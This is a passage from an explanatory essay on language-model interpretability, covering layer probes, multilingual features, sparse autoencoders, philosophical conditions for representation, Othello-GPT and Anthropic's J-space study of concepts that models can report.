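Probes provide the more direct evidence for the middle layers. Lad and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer to tell whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, such as "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". The probes' accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked around the middle and then fell.

*Transformer Stages* (Kowshik and Loftus, 2024) summarises work by Emily Cheng and colleagues, who estimated how many independent directions the vectors vary along at each layer. In five models whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, they found only around ten, with a peak in the middle layers. At the peak, grammatical and semantic properties were easier to recover with probes, while surface details were harder to recover. The peak did not occur in untrained models or with random text, so it reflects something the models have learned about language.

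These results support the claim that information about meaning is easiest to extract from the middle layers, but they don't show that it is absent elsewhere. The probe's accuracy rose gradually, and even the starting vectors carry some of this information. In BERT, for example, the starting vector for "horse" is close to the one for "dog". Accuracy may fall after the peak because later layers discard the word's sense, or because they add so much information about the next token that a simple probe identifies the sense less accurately.

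Which token we probe also matters. Because of the causal mask, a probe on "bank" in "the bank of the river" could fail at every layer, even though the model has enough information to identify the word's meaning once it processes "river".

The middle also does not correspond to a fixed number of steps. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that the vectors in a deep model were best predicted from layers at the same relative depth in a shallower one, such as halfway up each model. The deeper model therefore seemed to spread the same kind of computation over more layers. In the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models, layers in the second half changed the stream much less than those in the first, and skipping them had less effect on the output. For questions that require several steps, the study found no evidence that the models used their extra depth to combine more intermediate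 results.

### The same features in several languages

"Small", "petit" and "小" have no tokens in common, so a model feature that responds to all three must track something other than spelling. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) looked for such features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers gave the model the same sentence in English, French and Chinese, asking for the opposite of "small", and traced which features led to the answer.

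Some features tracked smallness, others the request for an opposite, and others the language. Of the 27 features in the groups the researchers considered multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts. Only ten were influential enough to appear in the simplified diagrams for all three, so the mechanisms were similar but not identical.

The researchers then changed one part of the process at a time:

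- They replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", taken from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used.
- They replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", again from an English prompt, and got the opposite of "hot" in the right language.
- They replaced the early features that tracked the language, and the model gave the same answer in a different language.

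The first of these interventions needed six times the features' usual strength, which suggests that the features are only part of the mechanism. The method also doesn't capture how features change which tokens attention heads attend to, and an important step from "opposite" to "large" seemed to depend on such a change.

To see how general this was, the researchers compared paragraphs with their translations. At each layer, they divided the number of features active in both texts by the number active in either. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers and low at both ends, where the model has to handle the words of a particular language. Anthropic reports that larger models share more features between languages. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the shared features still affected English output words more directly than words in other languages.

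*When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether concepts can move between languages in EuroLLM, a 1.7-billion-weight model trained mainly on European languages. In the paper's example, the model is translating the Estonian word for "skirt" into French. The researchers replace its vectors at the end of the Estonian word with averages of those recorded while it was translating "mill" from Spanish to English and from Polish to Russian. The model then outputs "moulin", French for "mill". Vectors tied to one language would be unlikely to change the concept without also changing the output language.

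They tested this with 256 pairs of nouns at 26 points in the model's training. For most pairs of languages, even early in training, inserting the vectors produced the right word at least as often as asking the model for the translation directly. But some of the apparent improvement did not come from better translation. When asked to translate the French word "coin", which means "corner", the model copied it, since "coin" is also an English word. Inserting vectors from other languages can prevent this copying without adding to the model's knowledge of French.

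Körner and colleagues replaced the vectors at a chosen layer and all later ones, so the experiment doesn't show that the concept is located at a single layer. The training text also included translations, which give a model direct evidence about which words in different languages correspond.

Models also process grammar across several layers. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that changing activations affected the same constructions across languages far enough above chance to suggest shared mechanisms. The relevant information moved from early positions in the text in the early layers, to middle positions in the middle layers, to the last position in the layers near the end.

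Overlap between languages also grows as a text goes on. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports a preliminary result in which the last sentences of matching English and French paragraphs shared more features than the first sentences did, while the last sentences of unrelated paragraphs shared fewer. Noise or sentence position alone should not produce this difference. The researchers think the model builds a richer representation as it receives more context.

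Features shared across languages are better evidence of meaning than a word-sense probe, because interventions show that the model uses them. A sceptic can still reply that a multilingual dictionary links "small", "petit" and "小" without linking any of them to size. The experiments show that the model separates what translations have in common from the wording of each language. Whether the common part is about anything doesn't depend on the layer where we find it.

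### Models with other connections

Some recent designs change the skip connections that much of this depends on. One of them, hyper-connections, replaces the single stream with several parallel ones and mixes them between blocks using learned weights. The final vector can still be a weighted sum of what the layers added, but later mixing changes the weight of each contribution. For example, if every block kept only 90% of the existing stream before adding its own output, a contribution from ten blocks earlier would shrink to about 35% of its original size. A logit lens would have to account for this rescaling. Meaning could still build up gradually, although a model that can fade out old information might have more distinct stages.

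Repeating blocks causes a different problem for assigning meaning to a layer. In GLM-5.4, the repeated layers process the stream at two depths with the same weights. A layer could help build features on its first run and form a prediction on its second.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has the closest thing to a built-in boundary, because most of a long prompt never passes through its upper half. Any information the model uses from a distant sentence has to be available by the midpoint. But training with this design may have pushed that information into the lower half, so we can't infer where an ordinary transformer would put it. The upper blocks also still have to combine the distant sentence with the most recent text before the model can answer a question about that sentence.

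## Do the internal vectors represent anything?

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features that "small", "petit" and "小" share might be about size, or they might only be a useful intermediate step in predicting the next token. To decide, we need a reliable way to find such features and a standard for when a feature is about something, and researchers disagree about both.

### More features than dimensions

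Most of the search relies on the hypothesis that a model stores each property as a direction in the space of its activations. A vector of 5,120 numbers has room for only 5,120 directions at right angles to one another, and a model that can discuss most of Wikipedia presumably needs to store many more properties than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, models fit in the extra properties by using directions that are only nearly at right angles.

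Suppose the toy model has to track music as well as water and money, still with two numbers per vector. It could space the three directions evenly, 120 degrees apart:

water (1, 0), money (−0.5, 0.87), music (−0.5, −0.87)

A text about water alone gives the vector (1, 0). Its dot product with each of the other directions is −0.5, which a ReLU turns into the correct value, 0. A text about both water and money gives the sum of their directions, (0.5, 0.87), whose dot product with each of them is only 0.5 when it should be 1. Superposition causes this interference, which does little harm if the properties rarely occur together.

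Any two features interfere with each other much less in a large model. Two directions picked at random in 5,120 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.014, positive or negative, and the number of directions that overlap so little grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. These small overlaps can still add up when many features are active at once.

Elhage and colleagues built small networks that clearly use superposition. The evidence for large models is less direct. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) rely on the theory in *Scaling Monosemanticity* but admit that it "still isn't that tested".

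### Sparse autoencoders

If a model does use superposition, its features won't line up with single neurons, and researchers have to find the directions some other way. They can train a sparse autoencoder to rebuild a model's activation vector x from a few directions out of a very large set:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + … + f_F d_F

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is how active the feature is. The vectors wᵢ, the numbers bᵢ and the constant vector c are also learned. Training minimises the average of

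‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + … + f_F‖d_F‖)

over a large sample of activations. The first part penalises a bad reconstruction. The second penalises activity, which pushes most of the fᵢ to zero, and λ sets the balance between them. Nobody tells the autoencoder which features to look for. Researchers name each feature afterwards, usually by reading the texts that activate it most.

Templeton and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. The largest had 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active for any one token. Most features did not correspond to neurons. In a random sample from the smallest autoencoder, 82% of features had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the earlier layers. Randomly chosen features were also much easier to interpret than randomly chosen neurons, although *Transformer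 Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* later found that features had a much smaller advantage over the keys and values of feed-forward layers.

Templeton and colleagues describe many of the method's serious faults. About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder were "dead": they never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. The penalty on activity also makes the remaining activations too low. If x is (1, 0) and λ is 0.2, the loss from rebuilding x from the water direction at strength f is (1 − f)² + 0.2f, which is lowest at f = 0.9, although the right value is 1. The set of features is also far from complete, and Templeton and colleagues estimate that finding every feature in every layer by this method would take more computation than training the model did.

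The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. When Gurnee replaced a model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstructions, the model's predictions went wrong in ways that random errors would not produce, so the unexplained part probably includes something the model was using.

A more basic problem is that nobody has a list of the true features to check the results against. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that using a sparse autoencoder means assuming that features are directions and that only a few are active at a time. No method can separate the factors behind a set of data without assuming something about them, but this assumption could be wrong for some properties. The days of the week, for example, form a cycle, and a model might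 arrange them in a circle, which takes at least two dimensions. A sparse autoencoder could then split the circle into several features and hide what they have in common. Templeton and colleagues consider features with several dimensions quite plausible.

### Three conditions for content

A sparse autoencoder can therefore suggest that a direction tracks something, but it can't show that the direction is about it. Millière and Buckner draw on philosophical theories of representation to say what more is needed. For an internal state to be about some property:

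1. **It has to carry information about the property.** The state varies reliably with whether the property is present.
2. **The system has to use that information.** If we changed the state, the system's behaviour should change in a way that makes sense given what the state is about.
3. **It has to be possible for the state to be wrong.** It can indicate the property when the property is absent.

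Philosophers illustrate the last condition with a frog that snaps at flies and sometimes at bees. If a state in the frog's brain is about whatever causes it, it is about flies or bees, and it is never mistaken. To say that the frog mistook a bee for a fly, we need a reason to think the state is supposed to respond to flies. According to many theories, that reason is the state's function. Evolution can give a function to a state in a frog's brain, and training can perhaps do the same for a state in a language model.

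Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following Harding (2023), define the third condition in a way that researchers can test directly. They say a state can misrepresent a property if inserting activations from a text with the property makes the model more likely to treat a text without the property as having it. This test is useful but seems too easy to pass. In a row of dominoes, the fall of the third carries information about the second and knocks over the fourth. If we push the third by hand, the fourth falls just as if the second had fallen, yet no domino has misrepresented anything, because none of them is supposed to indicate anything. Millière and Buckner therefore hold that interventions alone can't distinguish a representation from a mere link in a causal chain.

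The first condition is also harder to establish than it looks. Researchers usually test for it by training a probe, but a probe can pick up something that merely correlates with the property. Millière and Buckner cite work by Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) on probes that seemed to detect whether a model represented a statement as true. Such probes did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements. They may have learned to recognise simple positive sentences of the kind found on Wikipedia.

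### Correcting a plural

Millière and Buckner show how to apply the conditions to a simple property, whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. English verbs have to agree with their subjects, even when another noun comes between them. After "The key to the cabinets", a model that relied on the nearest noun would wrongly predict "are".

Researchers first train a probe to distinguish singular subjects from plural ones and test it on new sentences. They then delete the information the probe relies on and check whether the model still gets its verbs right. Lasri and colleagues (2022) found that this deletion directly impaired subject-verb agreement. Finally, researchers take a mistake the model makes, such as "The key to the cabinets are". If the probe classifies the activations as plural, they shift the activations to singular, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether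 the model now predicts "is".

To see what the shift involves, suppose the number of the subject corresponds to the direction n = (0.6, 0.8), with singular subjects at about −2 along it and plural subjects at about 2. To move a vector x to the value t without changing it in any other direction, we compute

x′ = x − (n · x − t)n

If the mistaken vector is (2.5, 0), then n · x is 1.5, which the probe classifies as plural. Setting t to 0 deletes the information and gives (1.6, −1.2). Setting t to −2 gives (0.4, −2.8), which the probe classifies as singular.

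If moving the activations to singular corrects the verb, they probably encoded the wrong number for the subject and so caused the error. If they had encoded the right number and a later layer had failed to use it, the shift would have made no difference. Unlike the dominoes, this state also has a plausible function, because training rewards a model for predicting the right verb, and tracking the subject's number helps with that. However, this function concerns only words, and whether a state could acquire the function of tracking something outside language is a harder question.

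### The Golden Gate Bridge

Feature 31,164,353 in Templeton and colleagues' largest autoencoder responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Almost all of its strongest activations were on mentions of the bridge. It was also more active on average than any other feature when the model processed the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several other languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. It responded to photographs of the bridge too, although the autoencoder was trained only on text.

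Other features also respond to a concept whatever form it takes. Beckmann and Queloz describe an "eye" feature, reported by Tarng and colleagues (2025), that responds to words for "eye" in several languages, to the colon in ":)" and to lines of code that draw eyes.

When the Golden Gate feature is only weakly active, the text may be about another bridge or another San Francisco sight. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, objects that most of the feature's activations are unrelated to the bridge, so naming it after its strongest examples gives "a false sense of security". Templeton and colleagues had already acknowledged that weak activations are less specific, but pointed out that the strongest ones affect the model's behaviour most. Focusing on strong activations is reasonable as a guide to behaviour, but it leaves unclear what the feature represents, for the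 same reason as with the frog. A weak response to Alcatraz could be a small mistake by a feature about the bridge, or a correct response by a feature about San Francisco landmarks.

To test whether the feature affects what the model says, Templeton and colleagues fixed it at ten times its highest normal value. When asked about its physical form, Claude normally answers that it has none. With the feature fixed, it answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described its orange colour and its cables. For 24 hours in May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to a model altered in this way. According to the company's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model suggested spending ten dollars on the bridge's toll and wrote a love story about a car eager to cross the bridge.

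Beckmann and Queloz consider the sceptical objection that any system good at predicting text will contain internal variables that correlate with what the text is about, and that correlation alone is not representation. They reply that the amplified feature is more than a correlate because it drives the model's output. They add that the altered model applied the idea of the bridge to something that isn't a bridge, as a person might misapply a concept.

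The reply shows that the feature can cause talk of the bridge. It is weaker evidence that the feature does so at ordinary strengths, because ten times its normal maximum is far outside the range in which the model learned to operate. Deleting the feature and asking about the bridge would be a better test of use. A better test of error would start from a mistake the model makes on its own. Lisbon, for example, has a similar red suspension bridge. If the model placed a description of that bridge in San Francisco while the feature was strongly active, and lowering the feature's activation corrected the answer, the feature would have been wrong in the same way the plural was.

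Other features in the same study come closer to meeting the conditions. One responds to functions that add numbers in computer code, including those that add only by calling another function. When the model works out the result of such code, this feature is among the ten with the most influence on its answer, so the model appears to use it in normal operation. Templeton and colleagues then gave the model a function that multiplies 1 by 2 and fixed the feature at five times its maximum. The model answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs. The intervention changed both the calculation and the explanation, as we would expect if the feature stood for addition.

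Another feature responds to mistakes in code. It was active on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in three programming languages but not on the same misspelling in ordinary English, and it responded to division by zero. When the researchers amplified it, the model made up an error message for correct code. When they set it to a strongly negative value, the model gave the output of faulty code as if the bug weren't there, and with a small change to the prompt it rewrote the code correctly.

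### A board that the model never saw

The rules of a board game determine how a model ought to behave after an intervention, which is hard to say exactly with a bridge. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc has to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so the legal moves depend on discs that may have changed colour several times. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a transformer called Othello-GPT only on lists of moves, which didn't mention a board or the colour of a disc.

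Li and colleagues could read the state of the board from the model's activations, but linear probes for black and white discs did poorly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), by Nanda and colleagues, shows that linear probes do well when the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty", because the model records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. Suppose the activation for a square is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". A black disc then gives 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. To recover the colour, a probe would have to multiply this number by another that shows whose turn it is, but a linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the activations.

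The researchers could also change the model's internal board state by adding a vector to the activations that turned one of the opponent's discs into one of the player's own. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even though the list of moves it was given had not changed. A move that is legal only on the altered board is a mistake on the real one, so the internal state can be wrong. The state also has a plausible function, since the model has to predict legal moves and tracking the discs is a good way to do so.

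Othello-GPT therefore has a good claim to meet all three conditions. Millière and Buckner go further and call it a paradigm case of a "world model" in a minimal sense, meaning a set of internal states that the system's success depends on and whose relations mirror those in some domain. The requirement about success is needed because mirroring alone is too easy to achieve. The people in a cinema could mirror an Othello position if we had enough freedom in matching people to squares. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) also accepts the world-model reading. It used 132,588 championship games and almost 24 million synthetic ones, and concludes that models trained on such games learn the structure of the game rather than just memorising patterns.

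### Many local rules

Millière and Buckner report later evidence that Othello-GPT works out the board with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single compact method. The evidence comes from a 2024 post by jylin04 and colleagues and a paper by Vafa and colleagues. The model seems to have learned a large collection of local rules that sometimes conflict but whose combined output is usually right. One such rule might mark a disc as flipped whenever a certain square has just been taken and the squares beside it are occupied, without checking the rest of the line.

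If a world model has to represent its domain coherently, then Othello-GPT doesn't have one, even though its domain is small and regular. But the three conditions for content don't require coherence. The model may use the rules to work out the board, and an activation for a square can carry information, guide the next move and be mistaken even if a clumsy process produced it. People also use imperfect habits to keep track of a game, and we still take their beliefs to be about the board.

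Rules that led straight from the list of moves to the next move would be a bigger problem for the claim, because the model would not be using the board when those rules decided its answer. Nanda and colleagues found hints that several mechanisms predict legal moves late in the game. This is plausible, since with only a few squares left, a model could often do well by proposing any empty one. The model might therefore use its record of discs in some positions and hardly at all in others.

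What a model uses the board for also seems to depend on its training. Li and colleagues trained one version on championship games and another on synthetic games, then measured how much the record of each square influenced a prediction. The maps for the two versions differed greatly. This makes sense, because a model of expert play has to predict good moves, not just legal ones. Even so, Millière and Buckner know of no evidence that Othello-GPT uses its board to try out sequences of future moves. On theories that require a world model to support planning, the board would fall short for that reason too.

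### Could statistics explain it better?

In *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, Titus (2024) accepts that language models carry information about meaning but argues that meaning does not explain how they work. On this view, a system understands only if the meanings of its internal states explain its behavior. People use words systematically, so where words occur in text correlates closely with what they mean. A model sensitive only to where words occur would therefore still produce sensible text. Titus calls this explanation the Statistical Hypothesis and prefers it because it is simpler.

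One of Titus's examples starts from a well-known psychology experiment. People read that Linda is outspoken, studied philosophy and cares about social justice, and many then judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Bhatia (2017) found the same pattern in simple word-vector models, where the description of Linda was closer to "feminist bank teller" than to "bank teller", and took this as a sign that people may reason in a similar way. Titus replies that such descriptions occur with the word "feminist" more often than with "bank teller", which would explain the result even if nothing in the models tracked what it is to be a feminist.

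Titus thinks that sensitivity to how words occur is not the same as sensitivity to their meaning, because equating the two would misdescribe our own judgments. When we judge that Linda is a typical feminist, we judge whether a person has a certain property, not whether certain words go together.

The more promising defence, Titus grants, is that training on prediction may have produced states that track meaning, because tracking meaning helps to predict text. Geiger and colleagues (2021) used interventions to show that some of BERT's internal states behaved like steps in a logical inference. Titus doubts this evidence because the researchers had further trained that version of BERT on labelled examples of the structures they were looking for, and had not ruled out an explanation based on word statistics. Post-training does not obviously help either. It roughly doubled the truthfulness of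 InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, on one test, but mostly by making the model give uninformative answers such as "I have no comment" where it would otherwise have been wrong.

In 2023, Titus knew of no attempt at such a causal analysis of GPT-3 or ChatGPT. The later experiments on features help to fill this gap, but not all of them separate the two hypotheses. Amplifying a feature that tracked words often found near "Golden Gate" would also make the model talk about the bridge. The Golden Gate feature's response to photographs does not settle the matter either, because Titus extends the argument to images. A model could learn which patterns of pixels go with the caption "dollar bill" without tracking dollar bills. The feature for mistakes in code is harder to explain in terms of neighbouring words, since a misspelt variable and a division by zero look nothing alike. But error messages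 often follow both, so perhaps the feature tracks only whatever tends to precede them.

The Othello experiment is much closer to the contrast that Titus asks for. When the researchers alter the activations to flip a disc, the list of moves stays the same, so statistics about what usually follows that list predict no change. If the activations stand for the board, we can work out from the rules which predictions should change. Titus could answer that the altered activations resemble those a different list of moves would have produced, and that the model then follows the statistics for that list. But many different lists lead to the same position, and they have the board in common, so this answer would still have to refer to the board to explain the result.

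Part of the difficulty is that "statistical" can cover too much. Titus counts the probability that a certain word comes next as a statistical property. Every language model outputs such probabilities, however it computes them, so in this broad sense the Statistical Hypothesis is true even of a model that represents the board perfectly. The hypothesis competes with the semantic explanation only if it means that the model relies on something narrower, such as how often words occur near one another. Researchers can then test it feature by feature.

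The appeal to simplicity is also less decisive than it looks, because how simple a description is depends partly on who reads it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a good explanation compresses our observations into something shorter from which we can reproduce them. "This activation tracks whether the disc is mine" is short and predicts the effects of many interventions, while an equally accurate list of statistics about sequences of moves might be enormous. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the best explanation depends on the concepts its readers already have, and a description in terms of discs is short for people who know what a disc is.

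None of this answers another of Titus's points, that a representation which means "dog" plausibly must be related to dogs in some way. The Othello case doesn't settle this, because the list of moves fully determines the board, whereas a list of sentences about dogs doesn't determine any facts about dogs, and the sentences may be false.

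## Does the model reason with a small shared set of concepts?

Othello-GPT uses its record of the board only to predict moves. A person who notices that a letter is in Spanish can use that fact in many ways, such as to name the language, guess where the writer lives or fetch the right dictionary. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models also have internal concepts with many uses. These concepts account for a small part of the activations, but the models depend on them to answer questions about a text and to reason without writing down the steps.

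### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues looked for concepts that a model could put into words, whether or not it was about to. They measured how a very small change to the vector at one layer alters the final vectors, both at the same token and at later ones. For a single text, these effects form a matrix called a Jacobian. Each entry gives the change in one number of a final vector per unit of change in one number of the earlier vector. The researchers averaged these matrices over a thousand texts of 128 tokens each:

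J_ℓ = average of ∂x_final,t′ / ∂x_ℓ,t

The average covers all the texts, every position t and every position t′ from t onwards. To read a vector x from layer ℓ, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's usual last steps:

JLens_ℓ(x) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓx))

The result is a ranking of tokens, and the top few show what the vector makes the model more likely to say. The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ leaves every vector unchanged.

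Suppose one layer of the toy model keeps water in the second number, and later layers move it to the first. Adding 0.1 to the second number changes the final vector by (0.12, 0.03) in one text and by (0.08, −0.03) in another. The average change per unit is (1, 0). The effect on money differs between the texts and averages to zero, while the effect on water remains. If the layer also keeps money in its first number, J_ℓ swaps the two numbers. The Jacobian lens then turns the vector (0, 2) into (2, 0) and gives "flooded" a probability of 0.80, whereas the logit lens would give 0.80 to "lent".

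The tuned lens, which learns to match the model's final prediction, tends to show the answer early and miss the steps that lead to it. When Gurnee and colleagues tested the three lenses on prompts with known intermediate steps, the Jacobian lens found those steps most reliably.

### The J-space

For each token, the lens gives a direction that, when added to an activation, makes the model more likely on average to output that token now or later. The model has many more tokens than its activations have dimensions, so some mixture of these directions could reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of points that can be reached by adding only a few of the directions, usually no more than 25, in non-negative amounts.

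In the superposition example, with its three directions for water, money and music, a limit of one direction at a time would make the J-space three rays from the origin rather than the whole plane. The point in the J-space nearest to the vector (2, 1) is then (2, 0), on the water ray. This point is the vector's J-space component, and the remainder is (0, 1).

The researchers can also exchange one concept for another:

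x′ = x + V(σ(c) − c), where c = V⁺x

The columns of V are the directions for the two concepts. Multiplying x by V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, gives the amount of each concept in x, and σ swaps the two amounts. If an activation contains 3 units of "Spanish" and 0.5 of "French", the swap subtracts 2.5 times the "Spanish" direction and adds 2.5 times the "French" direction. The rest of the activation stays the same.

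### Testing for a workspace

The tests draw on global workspace theory, an account of consciousness that originated with Bernard Baars in 1988. According to the theory, the brain has many specialised processors that work in parallel without awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity, which makes it available to all of them. Gurnee and colleagues took five properties from this picture:

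1. **Report.** The system can put the concept into words.
2. **Control.** It can call up the concept when instructed to.
3. **Internal reasoning.** It uses the concept for unspoken steps.
4. **Flexible use.** Many different operations can work on the same concept.
5. **Selectivity.** Routine processing does not need the concept.

These properties concern what philosophers call access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning, speech and action. The researchers take no position on whether a model experiences anything. They ran most of the tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

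To test whether the model can report a concept it represents internally, researchers asked it to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the lens output just before the answer, and when they replaced it with "Rugby", the model named rugby. This success is not surprising, because the lens selects for something close to what the test measures.

In a test of the model's control over its J-space, it had to copy "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. Partway through "crookedly", the lens showed "orange". When the model was told to work out 3² − 2 instead, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". When the concept wasn't mentioned, it almost never appeared. This control is fairly crude, though. On these two kinds of task, mentioning a concept brought it into the J-space almost as often as telling the model to focus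 on it, and telling the model not to think about it made little difference.

The tests of internal reasoning used prompts such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping it for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, the swap produced the corresponding answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect at an earlier depth in the model than swapping the answers. This suggests that the swap didn't insert the answer directly, as it might if the direction for "ant" contained some of the direction for "6", because both swaps should then take effect at the same depth.

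The model also used the J-space to plan ahead. After "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight" before the model had written any of the next line, which ended in "the coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the planned rhyme affected the word before it. When Opus 4.5 solved (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing out the steps, 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the lens's output in that order.

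To test whether other parts of the activations would work just as well, the researchers obtained directions for concepts by averaging activations instead of using the lens, then split each direction into its J-space component and the remainder. The J-space component accounted for only 6–7% of the variance in the report test and about 10–15% in the reasoning test. The table shows how often swapping each part put the intended answer among the top five outputs in the report test, or made it the top answer in the reasoning test.

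| What the researchers swapped | Report | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The lens's own directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space activity held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row suggests that the remainder worked mostly by bringing the new concept into the J-space at a later layer.

To test flexible use, the researchers made the same swap in prompts with different questions. With "China" in place of "France", the model gave China's capital, language and continent. A larger test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each. The swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the J-space before the swap, so the model may represent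 them in some other way.

### Spanish or French?

The clearest evidence of selectivity comes from an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues. They gave the model several tasks about a Spanish passage that never names its language, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the tokens of the question.

| Task | Normal output | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
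| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language | Yes | Yes |

For the last task, the researchers had inserted a French sentence, which the model still detected even though the swap had relabelled the surrounding text as French. Across eight such passages, the swap changed, on nearly every trial, the answers that required naming the language or reasoning from it, but it had little effect on the other two tasks. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all the tasks, so a concept can be present without the model using it for a given task.

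The blog post *J-Space* describes this as two routes for using the same fact. One supports automatic language processing, and the other makes "Spanish" available for report and reasoning. However, the swap didn't change the vectors at the passage, and the model could still attend to those when it continued the text. The experiment shows that writing in Spanish doesn't depend on the label at the question, but it doesn't rule out a contribution from the same label earlier in the text.

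A second experiment made changes at every position. To continue a text with line breaks in the right places, a model must track how many characters fit on a line. Sonnet 4.5 did this with no numbers in the lens. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. Swapping the forties for the sixties changed the answer to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the length, the same swap changed "F" to "S". The swap did not move the line breaks, but the J-space held hardly any numbers to swap when the model was only continuing the text. The more telling result is that the model could count characters without numbers in the J-space and bring the count into it when a question required it.

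### Deleting the strongest concepts

The researchers also removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every token, over a range of layers. They kept the directions for any token the model was about to output, so that the deletion would affect its reasoning rather than simply block its answer.

With the widest range of layers, accuracy on questions like the one about the spider fell almost to zero. The model could still judge whether a sentence was grammatical, classify its sentiment, find an answer in a given text and pass multiple-choice tests of knowledge. It did much worse at analogies, summaries, translation and sonnets, often well below Haiku 4.5's normal performance. Its performance on school mathematics problems fell less when it wrote out its working, presumably because the written steps replaced some of those it would otherwise have held in the J-space.

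Gurnee and colleagues describe the split as one between flexible and automatic processing, but the results don't fit this perfectly. Deletion also damaged performance on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions for which the model has to produce the answer, while it hardly affected the multiple-choice tests. The split may therefore be partly between producing a particular answer and recognising one. The researchers say they can't yet predict which tasks will need the J-space.

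### How much fits

The lens gives meaningful results between about 38% and 92% of the way through the network. In earlier layers, its output looks mostly like noise, and in later layers, it mainly shows the next token. The early layers may hold no concepts that the model could report, or the lens may fail to read them.

One experiment gives the lower boundary some independent support. The researchers took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" and ended them with a blend of two countries' starting vectors:

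(1 − α)e_B + αe_A

As α increased from 0 to 1, activations in the early layers moved gradually from country B towards country A. From about 38% of the way through the model, they stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. This pattern was visible without the lens.

Within these layers, about 25 J-lens directions are typically active at once, and they never explain more than 10% of the variation in the activations beyond what random directions would. Several of these directions can reflect the same idea. For example, "whale", "fish" and "ocean" can all become active after the single word "shark". When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present in the J-space at a time, and one or two in any layer. When it read a list of 80 animals, nearly all of them appeared after the first few, including animals it had not yet read. It seems to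 have represented the category by activating its members. When the list changed from animals to colours, the animals soon disappeared.

Feed-forward layers amplify J-space directions up to about ten times as much as random ones, and a small group of attention heads copies them between tokens. Gurnee and colleagues tested these heads by adding a concept to the activations and asking the model what thought someone had implanted. The model named the concept in 54% of trials normally and in 9% with the heads disabled.

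### The Assistant's point of view

The base model already has a J-space, but post-training changes its contents. In one prompt, a user says they took 8,000 mg of Tylenol and their pain has gone. Before the sentence ends, the lens shows "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" in the post-trained model. For a normal dose of 1,000 mg, it shows "safe". In the base model, it shows words such as "pain" and "feels" for both doses. The post-trained model is already forming the reaction of the Assistant, the character it plays in a conversation, while the base model mostly represents what the user is saying. When users mentioned a bereavement in passing, words of sympathy appeared earlier and more strongly in the post-trained model, although both models expressed sympathy in their replies.

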